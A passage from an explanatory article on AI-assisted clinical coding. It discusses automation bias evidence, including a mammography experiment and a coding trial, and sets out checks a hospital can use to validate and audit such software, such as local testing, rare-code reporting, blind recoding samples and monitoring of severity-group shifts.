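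The second result is more worrying for a coding department. A list of suggested codes resembles the pre-marked notes, and a coder who adds fewer codes than usual leaves no visible error. Asking coders whether they still read the whole record would not detect the problem either, since the clinicians believed they had been careful.

Wrong advice can have a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5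 percent.

Coders may do better than that, because a sentence in the record often settles whether a code is correct, while a mammogram needs interpretation. But the Kaohsiung coders worked faster even with a model whose codes were mostly wrong, and the trial did not include independent recoding to check whether coders accepted wrong codes.

### Checks for a hospital

A hospital should first test the software on its own recent records, since BioMistral lost 13 points between two hospitals in the same country. Because the existing codes are likely to be incomplete, two coders should recode the test stays from the full record and resolve any disagreements before anyone looks at the software's output. The test should score the principal diagnosis separately, because the software had difficulty with it at Liège.

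A hospital's test of the software should also report rare codes separately. On the full code lists of two Chinese hospitals, CliniCoCo had a micro-F1 of 0.73 to 0.77 but a macro-F1 of only 0.20 to 0.25. The Danish model never predicted 20 percent of the codes. A hospital can't test each rare code individually. If a code occurs in one stay per thousand, a year of 20,000 stays contains about 20 examples, and software that finds 16 of them could have a true recall between 58 and 92 percent. The hospital can instead group codes by how often they occur, which gives a usable figure, and list the codes that the software never assigns.

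The software should attach a passage from the record to every code and store the passage's source and date. During the test, coders should grade the passages for wrong codes as well as right ones, because they will have to catch the wrong ones. A code with no passage, or with only a laboratory value, should go to a coder or be queried with the doctor, as the official documentation rules require.

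Once the software is in use, a coder who can't see its suggestions should recode a random sample of stays. At 22 minutes per record, 200 stays take one coder about 73 hours. Comparing the new codes with the originals would reveal wrong codes that coders accepted and diagnoses that both the software and the original coder missed. The sample should include stays for which the software lowered the severity or suggested very little. A department could also plant known errors in a training copy of the system, such as the pneumonia code J18.9 beside a summary in which the doctor ruled out pneumonia, and count how many coders remove them.

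Finally, the finance department should track the share of stays in each severity group every month and compare it with the months before the hospital adopted the software. If the software moved 100 of a hospital's 1,000 yearly heart failure stays from the group without complications to the group with one, Medicare would pay about $221,700 more a year, using the illustrative weights from earlier. Coders should read a sample of those 100 records to check whether the patients received treatment or monitoring for the added condition, because Blue Cross Blue Shield complained that coded complexity rose without more treatment. They should also review stays that moved down a group, or the hospital will correct only the errors that cost it money in an audit.

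The hospital should repeat the local test whenever the classification changes, which in the United States happens every October.
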